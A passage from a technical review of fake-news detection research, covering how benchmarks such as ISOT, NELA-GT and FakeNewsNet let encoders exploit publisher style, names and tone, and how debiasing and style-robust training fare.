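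The HANS test set exposes this reliance on matching words. It includes pairs such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists", where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. A BERT without pretraining scored 49.9 per cent on HANS, which is chance level, while the pretrained BERT-base scored 62.5 per cent and RoBERTa-large 77.1 per cent.

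Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to a small number of counterexamples in the training data. Among 393,000 pairs, they found 727 in which the second sentence used only words from the first but did not follow from it. They then removed increasing numbers of the pairs most similar to these. Once they had removed 6.4 per cent of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model learn from rare exceptions to a pattern, but that the model still needs those exceptions in its training data.

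ISOT contains no Reuters articles labelled fake and no articles from flagged sites labelled real, so an encoder sees no counterexamples to the link between publisher and label. If the explanation for sentence pairs also holds for news, pretraining would not help the encoder correct that link. Longer training would not help either. BERT kept improving on HANS until about the tenth epoch, long after its ordinary validation score had levelled off, because it was slowly learning the counterexamples, which ISOT lacks.

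Verma suggests building corpora in which the same outlet supplies both classes, for instance by including articles that it later retracted or corrected. Such articles are scarce, and a handful may not be enough. Tu and colleagues examined a second task, recognising whether two questions mean the same thing. They found 247 counterexamples among 364,000 pairs, but pretraining improved results on the corresponding test little or not at all. These counterexamples depended on subtle differences in word order, and models needed far more examples to learn them. The difference between a sound Reuters report and one that the agency had to retract is probably subtler still, and may not be visible in the text.

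## NELA-GT: recognising the publisher instead of judging the article

All of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters, so a classifier can score 99 per cent by learning that agency's house style. NELA-GT has hundreds of publishers, so no single style marks its reliable articles. Experiments with it show that an encoder can still learn to recognise individual publishers and associate each with its label.

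### How the articles got their labels

For *NELA-GT-2018*, Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) gathered 713,534 articles that 194 outlets published between February and November 2018. Their program read each outlet's news feed twice a day. They began with 92 outlets from an earlier collection, then searched Google for headlines they already had and added outlets that carried similar articles. The outlets include mainstream, highly partisan and conspiracy sites.

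Nørregaard and colleagues took ratings of the outlets from eight sources, including NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Wikipedia's list of fake news sites. Forty outlets had no rating. Researchers call this use of publisher-level labels distant supervision. Besides the cost of checking individual articles and the narrow selection that fact-checkers make, Nørregaard and colleagues give two reasons for using such labels. An article can mislead by omitting context even if it contains no false statement, and an outlet's rating is available for every new article as soon as it appears.

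The next release, *NELA-GT-2019* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2020), added a single three-way label based on Media Bias/Fact Check alone. An outlet is "unreliable" if the site lists it under conspiracy or pseudoscience, or rates its factual reporting low or very low. It is "mixed" if the rating is mixed, and "reliable" if the rating is high or very high. This is why the *Daily Mail*'s accurate report on Roy Moore's lawsuit counts as unreliable.

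*NELA-GT-2022* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2022) describes a release of 1.78 million articles from 361 outlets. To avoid copyright problems, the team replaced seven words in every hundred of the longer articles with "@" signs. They also urged researchers to use stricter tests than usual. In January 2024, they withdrew the NELA-GT collections from public download.

### Familiar and unfamiliar publishers

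Zhou and colleagues ran their main experiments on the 2018 articles with the 2019 labels. They preferred NELA to FakeNewsNet because its articles come directly from the outlets. On FakeNewsNet, a word-count model relied largely on celebrity names. They compared logistic regression on headlines with RoBERTa, which received either the headline alone or the headline and the article. Half the articles in every set were reliable.

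They tested each model on a random split and on five publisher-disjoint splits. They also repeated the random split with shuffled labels, explained below. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation over the publisher-disjoint splits in brackets.

| Model and input | Random split | Publisher-disjoint split | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
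| Logistic regression, headline | 77.5 | 67.2 (4.1) | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa, headline | 85.2 | 70.4 (4.3) | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.9 | 80.4 (11.9) | 95.0 |

RoBERTa misclassified 3 per cent of full-text articles from familiar publishers and almost 20 per cent of articles from unfamiliar ones. Accuracy on unfamiliar publishers also depended heavily on which ones were in the test set, ranging from below 60 per cent on the worst split to over 90 per cent on the best. With only five splits and so much variation, the average of 80.4 per cent could easily be off by five points.

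When both models received only headlines, RoBERTa's lead over the linear baseline also shrank, from almost eight points on the random split to three on new publishers. Much of what RoBERTa had learned beyond individual words therefore helped only with publishers in its training data.

For the shuffled-label test, Zhou and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels among the outlets, so a respected broadcaster might be labelled "unreliable" and a conspiracy site "reliable". All articles from one outlet still shared a label, but the label had nothing to do with reliability. RoBERTa still scored 95.0 per cent, which it could do only by recognising the outlet and memorising its label.

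This shows that a model can score 95 per cent on a random split of NELA without learning anything about reliability. RoBERTa's 96.9 per cent with the true labels is therefore no evidence that it had learned to recognise reliability, although it may have worked differently with those labels. With headlines alone, both models did about 11 points better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones. A headline contains fewer clues to its publisher, so patterns that reliable outlets share probably helped somewhat. With the full article, RoBERTa could identify the publisher so well that such patterns could add little.

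Some later projects have adopted the stricter split. *TRACE* (2025), which scores the reliability of web pages, put 80 per cent of its sources in the training set and kept the rest for validation and testing, to prevent the model from memorising sources.

### Which new publishers a classifier gets right

RoBERTa's 80.4 per cent on new publishers is well above guessing, so something carries over from one outlet to another. Zhou and colleagues suspected that a new outlet is easy to classify if it resembles one in the training data. For each test outlet $s$, they compared its distance $d$ to the nearest training outlet with the opposite label and to the nearest with the same label:

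$$\text{similarity}(s) = \frac{\min_{t \in \text{opposite}} d(s,t)}{\min_{t \in \text{same}} d(s,t)}$$

A high value means the outlet is much closer to one with the same label than to one with a different label. With straight-line distance, the value averaged 11.6 for the ten outlets RoBERTa classified best and 5.8 for the ten it classified worst. Three other distance measures gave the same order.

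However, the measure is partly circular. The distances come from the CLS vectors of the same fine-tuned RoBERTa, and fine-tuning pulls together the vectors of articles that the model gives the same label. An outlet that RoBERTa classifies correctly, for whatever reason, will therefore tend to look similar to others with its label. Distances from an encoder never trained on these labels would be a better test.

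Headlines that RoBERTa classified correctly often contained words about sport, while those it got wrong were mostly about politics, where misinformation is a greater concern.

Zhou and colleagues tested models trained on the 2018 articles on each month of 2019, and accuracy did not fall steadily as the gap grew. They suggest that the models may not memorise events, or that reliable and unreliable outlets report the same events, so knowing the event does little to predict the label. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025), a much larger study, supports the second explanation. It followed 146,000 stories through 29 million articles and found considerable overlap between the stories that trustworthy and untrustworthy sites covered. In Twitter15, by contrast, nearly all tweets about an event share a label, which is why models did so badly on new events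 there. Zhou and colleagues still warn that a longer gap, or an upheaval such as the pandemic, could change the result.

### misinfo-general: a cleaned version of NELA

Verhoeven and colleagues built a benchmark called misinfo-general from the six NELA collections covering 2017 to 2022. They wanted to keep NELA's size and variety but make the publishers harder to recognise.

They discarded the old labels, which contained many errors, and matched each article's web address to a publisher. They removed social media sites and aggregators such as the Drudge Report, which mostly republish other outlets' work. They relabelled the remaining 488 publishers using the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings of October 2024. They labelled outlets that the site classed as "questionable source", "conspiracy-pseudoscience" or "satire" as unreliable, and all others as reliable.

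They then removed duplicates, including any article that shared more than 5 per cent of its sentences with others from the same publisher. Many duplicates were not news, including error messages, podcast announcements and the Lord's Prayer. If an error message appears on only one publisher's pages, a classifier can learn the label from it. Finally, they replaced web addresses, Twitter handles and each outlet's mentions of its own name with neutral markers. Of the original 7.2 million articles, 4.2 million remained. Some bylines and appeals for donations survived the cleaning.

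The baseline model is DeBERTa-v3, but Verhoeven and colleagues kept most of it frozen. They trained the classification layer and the small layer before it, and let the word vectors change very slightly. The model could therefore adapt to the data much less than Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa could, and full fine-tuning may have given different scores.

Because the share of unreliable articles varies between tests, they report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes all four kinds of outcome into account. If $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of articles correctly and wrongly flagged, and $TN$ and $FN$ the numbers correctly and wrongly passed, then

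$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Random guessing gives an MCC of 0 and a perfect classifier gives 1. A classifier that flags 120 of 1,000 articles as fake and catches 80 of the 100 fakes has an accuracy of 94 per cent but an MCC of 0.70.

### Six kinds of shift

For each kind of shift, Verhoeven and colleagues compared the score on articles like those in training with the score on articles that differed in one respect:

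- **Time:** they trained on one year and tested on the same publishers in other years.
- **Event:** they held out every article that contained a word related to COVID-19.
- **Topic:** they grouped the articles into ten topics and held out the smallest ones. For 2020, these were local politics, crime, armed conflict and the Biden administration.
- **Publisher:** they held out the publishers with the fewest articles.
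- **Political leaning:** they held out all left-leaning or all right-leaning publishers.
- **Type of misinformation:** they held out all "questionable" or all "conspiracy-pseudoscience" publishers.

| Articles held out for testing | MCC on familiar kind | MCC on held-out kind |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Small topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
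| Small publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Even on the random split, the model scored only 0.46, mainly because it missed many unreliable articles. The frozen encoder, the cleaning, the larger number of publishers and the uneven classes could all have contributed, and the study does not separate their effects.

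Detection performance did not fall on the pandemic test set. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they wrote about other subjects. But a model that recognised publishers by their style would also have maintained its performance, since the publishers stayed the same. The test set was also rather broad, because keywords such as "mask" and "lockdown" occur in articles on other subjects.

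The average for other years combines uneven results. Models trained on 2020, 2021 or 2022 did almost as well on the other two years as on their own. All models did badly on 2017, for which NELA had quite different publishers and used an older collection method. This broadly agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a gap of a year or so matters little if the publishers are similar.

Performance dropped most when the kind of publisher changed. The model coped with conspiracy sites it had never seen, possibly because their subjects are distinctive. It did much worse on "questionable" sites, many of which imitate ordinary news. This is a problem for fake-news detection, because the sites that look most like real news are the ones readers need help with.

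### Whether the cleaning hid the publishers

Verhoeven and colleagues tested whether the model could still recognise publishers by training it to name the publisher of each article. It reached an MCC of only 0.18, compared with 0.46 for reliability, and succeeded mainly with the most prolific outlets. They conclude that recognising publishers cannot fully explain the model's results.

That is probably true of this model, but the test is weaker than the shuffled-label test because identifying one publisher out of hundreds is harder than learning which of two labels goes with a style. A mostly frozen encoder is also poorly suited to both tasks. Shuffling the labels of the cleaned articles and fully fine-tuning an encoder on them would show directly how much of the shortcut remains.

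Another experiment gives better evidence that publishers share useful features. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the model 15 times on the 2021 articles, leaving each publisher out of five of the runs. For most publishers, the model's confidence in the correct label hardly changed when they were left out, so it could learn the label from other outlets. The largest drops in confidence were among large reliable publishers, including the BBC and CBS News.

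Masking names also cannot hide a publisher from a model that has already learned a lot about the news. On a sample of 28,000 articles, the fine-tuned model had an MCC of 0.41, while the prompted language models Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek Reasoner reached 0.46 and 0.52. The prompted models' written reasoning often mentioned the organisations quoted in an article and how reliable they were. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore suspect that the comparison is biased towards these models, because their pretraining data may have included the same articles or covered the same events.

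### Rare publishers and political leanings

In most years of the data, a tenth of the publishers wrote about half of the articles, so an average over articles mostly reflects the model's performance on large publishers. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore calculated the accuracy for each publisher and used a regression to see what it depended on. Each tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles multiplied the odds of a correct classification by 1.91, so an increase from 10 articles to 1,000 multiplies them by $1.91^2 \approx 3.6$. (The paper gives 3.82, apparently because it doubles the factor instead of squaring it.) If the model classified half of a rare publisher's articles correctly, it would classify about 78 per cent correctly for a similar publisher with a hundred times as many training articles.

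The regression also gives an estimated accuracy, in per cent, for each category and political leaning.

| Category of publisher | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 86 | 93 | 79 |
| Questionable source | 46 | 46 | 31 |
| Conspiracy or pseudoscience | 32 | 79 | 31 |
| Satire | 7 | – | 14 |

The model wrongly flagged about 21 per cent of the articles from reliable right-leaning publishers, three times the rate for reliable publishers in the centre. It also missed more of the articles from questionable publishers on the right than on the left, although the training data contained far more unreliable publishers on the right. Changing the threshold would not solve this, because it would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. A platform that used such a model to filter news would treat outlets unequally because of their politics, even when Media Bias/Fact Check rated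 them equally reliable.

Training on more publishers helps. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the publisher test with only the most prolific publisher of each category in the training data, which still left hundreds of thousands of articles. The average performance gap between familiar and new publishers grew from 0.1 to 0.5, then narrowed again when they added a second and a third publisher per category. ISOT, whose only reliable publisher is Reuters, resembles the worst case in this experiment.

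### From the United States to the United Kingdom

Most NELA outlets are American. In *Do All Good Actors Look The Same?*, Horne, Gruppi and Adalı (2020) asked whether a classifier trained on American news would work in Britain. They took five reliable American outlets, such as NPR and CBS News, five reliable British ones, such as the BBC and the *Guardian*, and five unreliable ones, such as Infowars. Each supplied 1,000 articles.

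They trained random forests and SVMs, not encoders, on either 194 hand-made measures of style, complexity, bias and emotion or document vectors from Doc2Vec, an older method. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of these classifiers. "Scaled" means they had brought all the measures to a comparable range.

| Classifier | Reliable outlets in training | Familiar outlets | New outlets | Other country |
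|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, hand-made | US | 90.4 | 66.5 | 48.8 |
| Random forest, hand-made | UK | 87.3 | 68.9 | 78.4 |
| Random forest, hand-made, scaled | US | 86.0 | 43.7 | 75.5 |
| SVM, hand-made, scaled | US | 85.0 | 79.0 | 41.3 |
| SVM, Doc2Vec, scaled | UK | 88.4 | 85.7 | 53.2 |

The classifiers that did well on new outlets tended to do badly in the other country, and vice versa, probably because the test in the other country seems to have included only reliable articles. A classifier that labels unfamiliar writing "reliable" by default would do well on that test but miss new unreliable outlets, while one that defaults to "unreliable" would do the opposite. The SVM trained on American news apparently labelled nearly 60 per cent of the articles from the BBC and the other British outlets unreliable.

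Horne and colleagues found that new unreliable outlets were harder to classify than new reliable ones. They attribute this partly to the lack of editors and style guides at unreliable outlets, whose writing varied much more. The exact figures mean little with five outlets per class, and they note that an earlier study with more data had much better results on new outlets. The experiment does show that a classifier can label text unreliable just because it differs from the reliable outlets in the training data, which also seems to have happened when DistilBERT classified Reuters' world news.

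### Training on NELA, testing elsewhere

Outlet-based labels are noisy but plentiful. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, tested whether the quantity makes up for the noise. They fine-tuned BERT on NELA-GT-2019 and three smaller datasets (ISOT, FakeNewsNet and one from a Kaggle competition). They kept only the NELA outlets labelled reliable or unreliable, which removed about half of the articles. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

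| Training data | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

BERT trained on NELA did better on each dataset than BERT trained on either of the other two small datasets. On the Kaggle data, it even beat the model trained on Kaggle. Kishi and colleagues think the competition's training-test split leaks less information than a random split. But nothing they tried scored much above 0.70 on that test set, which could also mean that some of its labels are wrong. The ISOT-trained model had only 28.5 per cent accuracy on FakeNewsNet, where about a quarter of the articles are fake, so it must have labelled nearly everything fake.

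Adding the NELA articles and labels to each small training set raised scores on the other datasets by 27 points on average, and lowered the score on the dataset the training set came from by only 0.7 points. Nearly all of this gain comes from NELA, since the combined training sets averaged 0.733 on the datasets they did not include, while NELA alone averaged 0.744 on the same tests.

Kishi and colleagues also tried ignoring the outlet labels and using virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels because it penalises any change in the classifier's output. This raised scores on the same dataset by 0.7 points, but usually helped less on other datasets than the outlet labels did. For BERT trained on Kaggle, the score on ISOT fell from 0.816 to 0.616.

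These results are the best evidence that outlet labels teach an encoder something more widely useful, though what it learns may still be about publishers. The NELA collections also include Reuters, and Kishi and colleagues do not mention removing the agency's name from ISOT. A high score on ISOT may therefore partly reflect familiarity with Reuters.

They also tested the NELA-trained model on the following year's collection, and its score fell from 0.787 to 0.613. The passage of time could explain the drop, which would contradict the other two studies, but so could either of two other changes. NELA-GT-2020 has 519 outlets and its predecessor 261, so at least 258 were new. The share of unreliable articles in the test also rose from 22 to 52 per cent.

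### When it helps to recognise the publisher

Recognising unreliable publishers may be useful in itself. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) argues that outlets which have published false or biased material are more likely to do so again, so checking the source can identify likely fakes as soon as they appear. *Can We Spot the "Fake News" Before It Was Even Written?* (2020) argues that checking outlets is far more feasible than checking articles, though it gives only an "imperfect" first idea of whether to trust a story.

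For outlets that have already been rated, this is a good reason to use the ratings, but not to use an encoder. A platform can look up the web address in a list, which takes almost no computation and never mistakes one outlet for another. Zhou and colleagues also argue that once a list blocks the known unreliable sites, the remaining task is to classify sites with few or no labelled articles, which a random split does not test. Recognising the publisher from the text could still help when an article circulates without its source, for instance when someone pastes it into a social media post, or when a blocked site returns under another name. None of these studies tested such cases.

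A classifier that only recognises publishers gives every article from an outlet the same score, so it cannot separate that outlet's true articles from its false ones, however accurate the outlet ratings are. *False memories to fake news* (2026), a study of how researchers use the word "misinformation", criticises outlet-based measurement for assuming that everything an unreliable source publishes is untrue. Verhoeven and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that an article from a reliable outlet is more likely to be accurate. They read 157 articles from all categories of publisher and judged 30 not credible, 26 of them from questionable or conspiracy publishers, which supports their assumption. But they judged each article by whether it broke journalistic norms, so a well-written fabrication could have passed.

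Reliable outlets cause the opposite problem. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) studied articles from reliable outlets that Twitter users shared alongside fake news. These articles were more likely than others from the same outlets to contain storylines found in misinformation, which suggests that people use accurate reports to support misleading claims. MIT Sloan describes a study of vaccine-related headlines on Facebook. The most influential vaccine-sceptical headline came from the *Chicago Tribune* and was about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. It received over six times as many views as all the content flagged as misinformation combined. A list of unreliable outlets would not normally include the *Tribune*.

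Mixed outlets are the hardest case for this method because no single label fits their articles. Kishi and colleagues excluded these outlets, so their scores don't measure performance on them. In misinfo-general, an outlet with a mixed factual record can count as reliable, and all four non-credible articles from "reliable" publishers came from outlets with mixed or worse records.

A text classifier would be most valuable for new outlets, which have no rating to look up. It can classify all of an outlet's articles and take the majority verdict. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa classified 88 per cent of new outlets correctly from their headlines, compared with 69 per cent for always choosing the more common label. But it did worse on outlets with fewer than a hundred articles, and a new site may not have many more than that. In *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, Burdisso,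 Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024) estimated reliability from how news sites interact on the web, without reading the articles. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with journalists' scores. This method avoids the problem of house style, but a new site will have few connections to analyse.

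## PolitiFact and GossipCop articles: celebrity names, tone and rewriting by language models

*FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) takes its fake articles from two fact-checking sites: PolitiFact, which covers politics, and GossipCop, which covered entertainment. The fact-checkers judged each story separately, so the dataset avoids NELA's problem of counting accurate reports as unreliable because of the outlet that published them. It also includes the tweets that shared each article and the profiles of the users who posted them, but text-only detectors use just the articles.

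### How the fact-checkers' choices shaped the data

| Part | Fake articles | Real articles | Where the real articles came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 432 | 624 | PolitiFact's verdicts |
| GossipCop | 5,323 | 16,817 | E! Online |

GossipCop rated stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). Almost 90 per cent scored below 5, because the site mainly aimed to expose fake stories. Shu and colleagues used these low-scoring stories as the fake class. To get enough real articles, they downloaded stories from the entertainment site E! Online and labelled them all real, so one publisher supplies the real class, as in ISOT. But detectors score far lower on GossipCop than on ISOT, possibly because entertainment sites cover the same people in a similar style, which would make E! Online harder to recognise than Reuters.

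GossipCop did not link to the stories it checked, so the team had to find them with Google. The site's headlines were no use as search terms because they were written to deny the story, as in "Jennifer Aniston, Brad Pitt NOT 'Just Married' Despite Report". A program therefore extracted the names and quoted words and searched for "Jennifer Aniston Brad Pitt Just Married". As a result, the team found many of its fake articles, but not its real ones, by searching for celebrities' names.

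Such a search can also return the wrong article. Zhou and colleagues found a report labelled unreliable that described how celebrities reacted on social media to a truck attack in New York. The report included the tweets themselves, so the label makes little sense, and they suspect that the search returned a different article from the one GossipCop checked.

For PolitiFact, the team usually had a link, and used an archived copy or a Google search when the page had disappeared. The 432 fake articles came from 301 publishers, 191 of which supplied only one article each. Memorising which publishers produce fake news, which works well on NELA, would therefore help little here.

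### What a word count finds in the headlines

Zhou and colleagues trained logistic regression on the words of FakeNewsNet's headlines and reached about 78 per cent accuracy. A BERT-based model that also received the full text of the articles reached 81 per cent, only about three points more. On r/Fakeddit, word counts had even done slightly better than BERT.

Both FakeNewsNet scores may be less impressive than they look, because three-quarters of the articles in the full dataset are real. If Zhou and colleagues kept those proportions, a program that labelled every article real would have scored 75 per cent.

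The five words that pointed most strongly to "unreliable" were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and a misspelling of "jennifer". The five for "reliable" were "season", "at", "2018", "the" and "awards". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to what fact-checkers choose to check. Most of the unreliable articles have clickbait headlines about celebrities. The reliable ones cover a wider range of subjects, including new seasons of television series, which rarely need a fact-check.

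*Fake News Theories* (Cao, Metzger and Zafarani, 2026), a review of social science research, reports the opposite prediction from psychological work on lying, that fake news should contain fewer names than real news. The link between names and fakes in FakeNewsNet therefore probably comes from how the data were collected, not from how people write when they make things up.

Two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways, so the small gap between the two models does not prove that BERT also relied on names. One way to test whether it did is to reduce the influence of names and see how the scores change.

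### Removing the effect of names

In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) found that a name in posts from the Chinese social network Weibo could be a good sign of truth in one period and a bad one in the next.

| Name | Posts, 2010–17 | Share fake | Posts, 2018 | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
| Nanjing | 158 | 69% | 51 | 8% |
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
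| McDonald's | 24 | 54% | 53 | 100% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |

A classifier trained on the older posts could learn to treat "Donald Trump" as a sign of real news, and would then miss many of the fake posts from 2018. Some of the older percentages are also based on very few posts, which makes them unreliable for predicting later ones.

Zhu and colleagues describe the problem as one of cause and effect. Names can influence the verdict directly, as when the mere presence of "Messi" makes a post seem real, or through the content, meaning what the post says about Messi. Their method, ENDEF, is meant to remove only the direct effect.

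It does this by training two models together. One receives only the names in a post and produces a score $r_E$. The other is an ordinary detector, such as BERT, which receives the whole text and produces a score $r_P$. The predicted probability that the post is fake combines the two:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\alpha r_P + (1-\alpha) r_E)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. An additional loss term trains the names-only model to predict the label by itself. After training, Zhu and colleagues discard that model and classify new posts with $\sigma(r_P)$ alone.

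The detector learns less from posts whose names already reveal the label, because a smaller gap between the prediction and the correct answer produces a smaller correction. Suppose that a post about Trump is real, the names-only model gives it a score of −5, and the detector gives it a score of 0. The combined score is −1, which is a probability of 0.27 that the post is fake. The gap is therefore 0.27, whereas the detector's score alone would have given a gap of 0.5.

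Zhu and colleagues added ENDEF to five detectors, trained them on articles published up to 2017 and tested them on articles from 2018. Averaged over ten runs, BERT's macro-F1 rose from 76.0 to 77.1 on Weibo and from 78.7 to 79.7 on GossipCop. Across all five detectors, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.6 points. They also tested ENDEF on almost 32,000 posts, 774 of them fake, from ten months of a working Chinese detection system. Company rules prevented them from publishing absolute scores, but BERT's macro-F1 rose by 0.6 per cent of its previous value.

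These gains are fairly consistent but small. Either names caused only a few of BERT's errors, or ENDEF removes only part of their influence, which is quite possible because the detector still receives the names. Part of the improvement may also come from ENDEF randomly deleting or masking some words and names during training, a common way to reduce overfitting. The study does not measure this effect separately.

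Zhu and colleagues suggest that detection improved less on GossipCop than on Weibo because GossipCop articles are longer, averaging 606 words, and contain more clues besides names. But the researchers cut every text to 170 tokens, so the detectors processed only the beginning of a typical GossipCop article.

### How fine-tuning changes a harmless word

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, examined how fine-tuning changes an encoder when a neutral word happens to predict the label. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on Amazon reviews selected so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the encoder single words and compared the resulting vectors to find each word's nearest neighbours.

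| Word | Neighbours before fine-tuning | Neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, online, picture | baffled, flawed, overwhelmed, disappointing |
| book | cook, store, feel, meat | benefited, perfect, reassured, amazingly |

Fine-tuning had moved "movie" closer to words that actually express disappointment, and the classification layer could no longer distinguish them. RoBERTa scored 95.7 per cent on test reviews selected like the training data, but 53.3 per cent on ordinary reviews containing "book" or "movie", hardly better than guessing.

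The same thing happens to names even without such selection. In a widely used set of film reviews, 92 per cent of the training texts that mention Spielberg are positive. The neighbours of "spielberg" included "rosenberg" and "goldberg" before fine-tuning, and "exquisite" and "remarkable" afterwards.

Since fine-tuning moves the word vectors too far, Chew and colleagues tried restricting the movement. One version adds a penalty to the loss for every weight $\theta_i$ that departs from its pretrained value $\theta_{0,i}$:

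$$\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

With this penalty, accuracy on the ordinary reviews rose from 53.3 to 91.3 per cent, close to the 95.6 per cent of a model trained on reviews without the artificial link. Accuracy on the selected reviews fell by only 0.4 points. Freezing the encoder completely raised accuracy on the ordinary reviews to only 77.3 per cent and lowered it by six points on the selected ones.

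Chew and colleagues used reviews and online comments, not news. In a detector trained on GossipCop, "Pitt" might move in the same way towards words typical of invented gossip, but they didn't test this. The penalty may also work less well on news. It helps when the encoder has already learned much of what the task requires during pretraining, as it has with praise and complaint, but it has probably learned much less about what makes a report false.

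### Articles rewritten in another publication's style

Zhu and colleagues regard writing style and emotion as signals that carry over to new data better than names do. According to theories reviewed by Cao and colleagues, fake news should use more intense and certain language and express more emotion, especially negative emotion, because its writers mainly want to attract attention and persuade. But writers can change an article's style and tone, or have a language model do it, without changing the article's claims.

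Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested how well detectors work on articles rewritten in a different style. They used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to rewrite fake test articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. They did not rewrite the training articles. They used balanced samples of PolitiFact and GossipCop, plus LUN (Labeled Unreliable News), with 3,750 articles from reliable sources and 3,750 examples of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The table gives macro-F1 scores. SheepDog is their own detector, described below.

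| Detector | Test articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | original | 85.0 | 74.5 | 81.0 |
| BERT | restyled | 72.3 | 69.0 | 56.4 |
| RoBERTa | original | 87.4 | 74.1 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa | restyled | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| DeBERTa | original | 86.3 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| DeBERTa | restyled | 74.6 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| SheepDog | original | 88.4 | 75.8 | 93.0 |
| SheepDog | restyled | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |

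On LUN, restyling reduced RoBERTa and DeBERTa almost to chance. An older convolutional network still scored 66.3, though it had done slightly worse than they had on the original articles. Wu and colleagues conclude that pretrained encoders may be more prone to overfit to style. Verma reached a similar conclusion about DistilBERT on ISOT. On GossipCop, the encoders lost only three to six points. Its fake and real articles may already have been similar in style, so the rewriting would have had less to reverse.

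The experiment shows how much the detectors rely on style, but it exaggerates what a propagandist could achieve. Wu and colleagues restyled the real and fake articles at once and do not report separate scores for them. A propagandist would restyle only the fakes, and nobody has much reason to make accurate news read like a tabloid.

#### Training a detector to ignore style

SheepDog is a RoBERTa trained on several versions of each article. GPT-3.5 rewrites every training article twice, once in a sober tone and once in an emotional or sensational one. The training loss has three parts:

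$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{news}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$$

The first loss is the usual cross-entropy on the original article. The second penalises differences between the model's predictions for the two rewritten versions and its prediction for the original, since only the style has changed. The third trains the model to identify what is wrong with a fake article, such as a lack of credible sources, using answers from GPT-3.5.

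Nearly all the benefit comes from the rewritten articles. Without them, SheepDog scored 53.3 on the restyled LUN articles, about the same as plain RoBERTa, but it still scored 84.8 without the reasons.

SheepDog had an advantage in this test because its training data included text by GPT-3.5 and the other encoders' did not. To check whether this mattered, Wu and colleagues trained another version on rewrites by a different model, LLaMA 2. It scored 80.8 on PolitiFact, 74.0 on GossipCop and 81.9 on LUN, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on using the same language model to rewrite the training and test articles. It could still depend on training on machine-written text of some kind.

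### Articles with a different emotional tone

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, instructed a language model to rewrite the same test articles, making real ones more negative in tone and fake ones more positive without altering any facts. RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on PolitiFact and from 74.1 to 58.0 on GossipCop. SheepDog's score fell from 89.9 to 78.4 on PolitiFact and from 77.1 to 70.6 on GossipCop, so training it to ignore style protected it only partly against changes in tone.

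The PolitiFact figures are imprecise because the test set has only 90 articles, so each one changes accuracy by more than a percentage point. The rewriting also changed facts in some articles. An expert compared 30 rewritten articles with the originals and found that all ten neutral versions had kept the facts, but only seven of the ten negative ones had. Most of the failures involved altered quotations. Some of the "real" articles in the negative test may therefore have contained false statements, in which case a detector was partly right to flag them.

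Tahmasebi and colleagues also tested neutral versions of all the articles, and concluded that detectors tend to label articles as real when their tone is neutral. Their main evidence comes from LLaMA 3.1, a prompted language model. It correctly labelled 22 of the 45 fake PolitiFact articles in their original form, but labelled the neutral versions of ten of those 22 as real. The results for fine-tuned encoders are less clear. The table shows each detector's errors on the neutral versions, calculated from the published scores.

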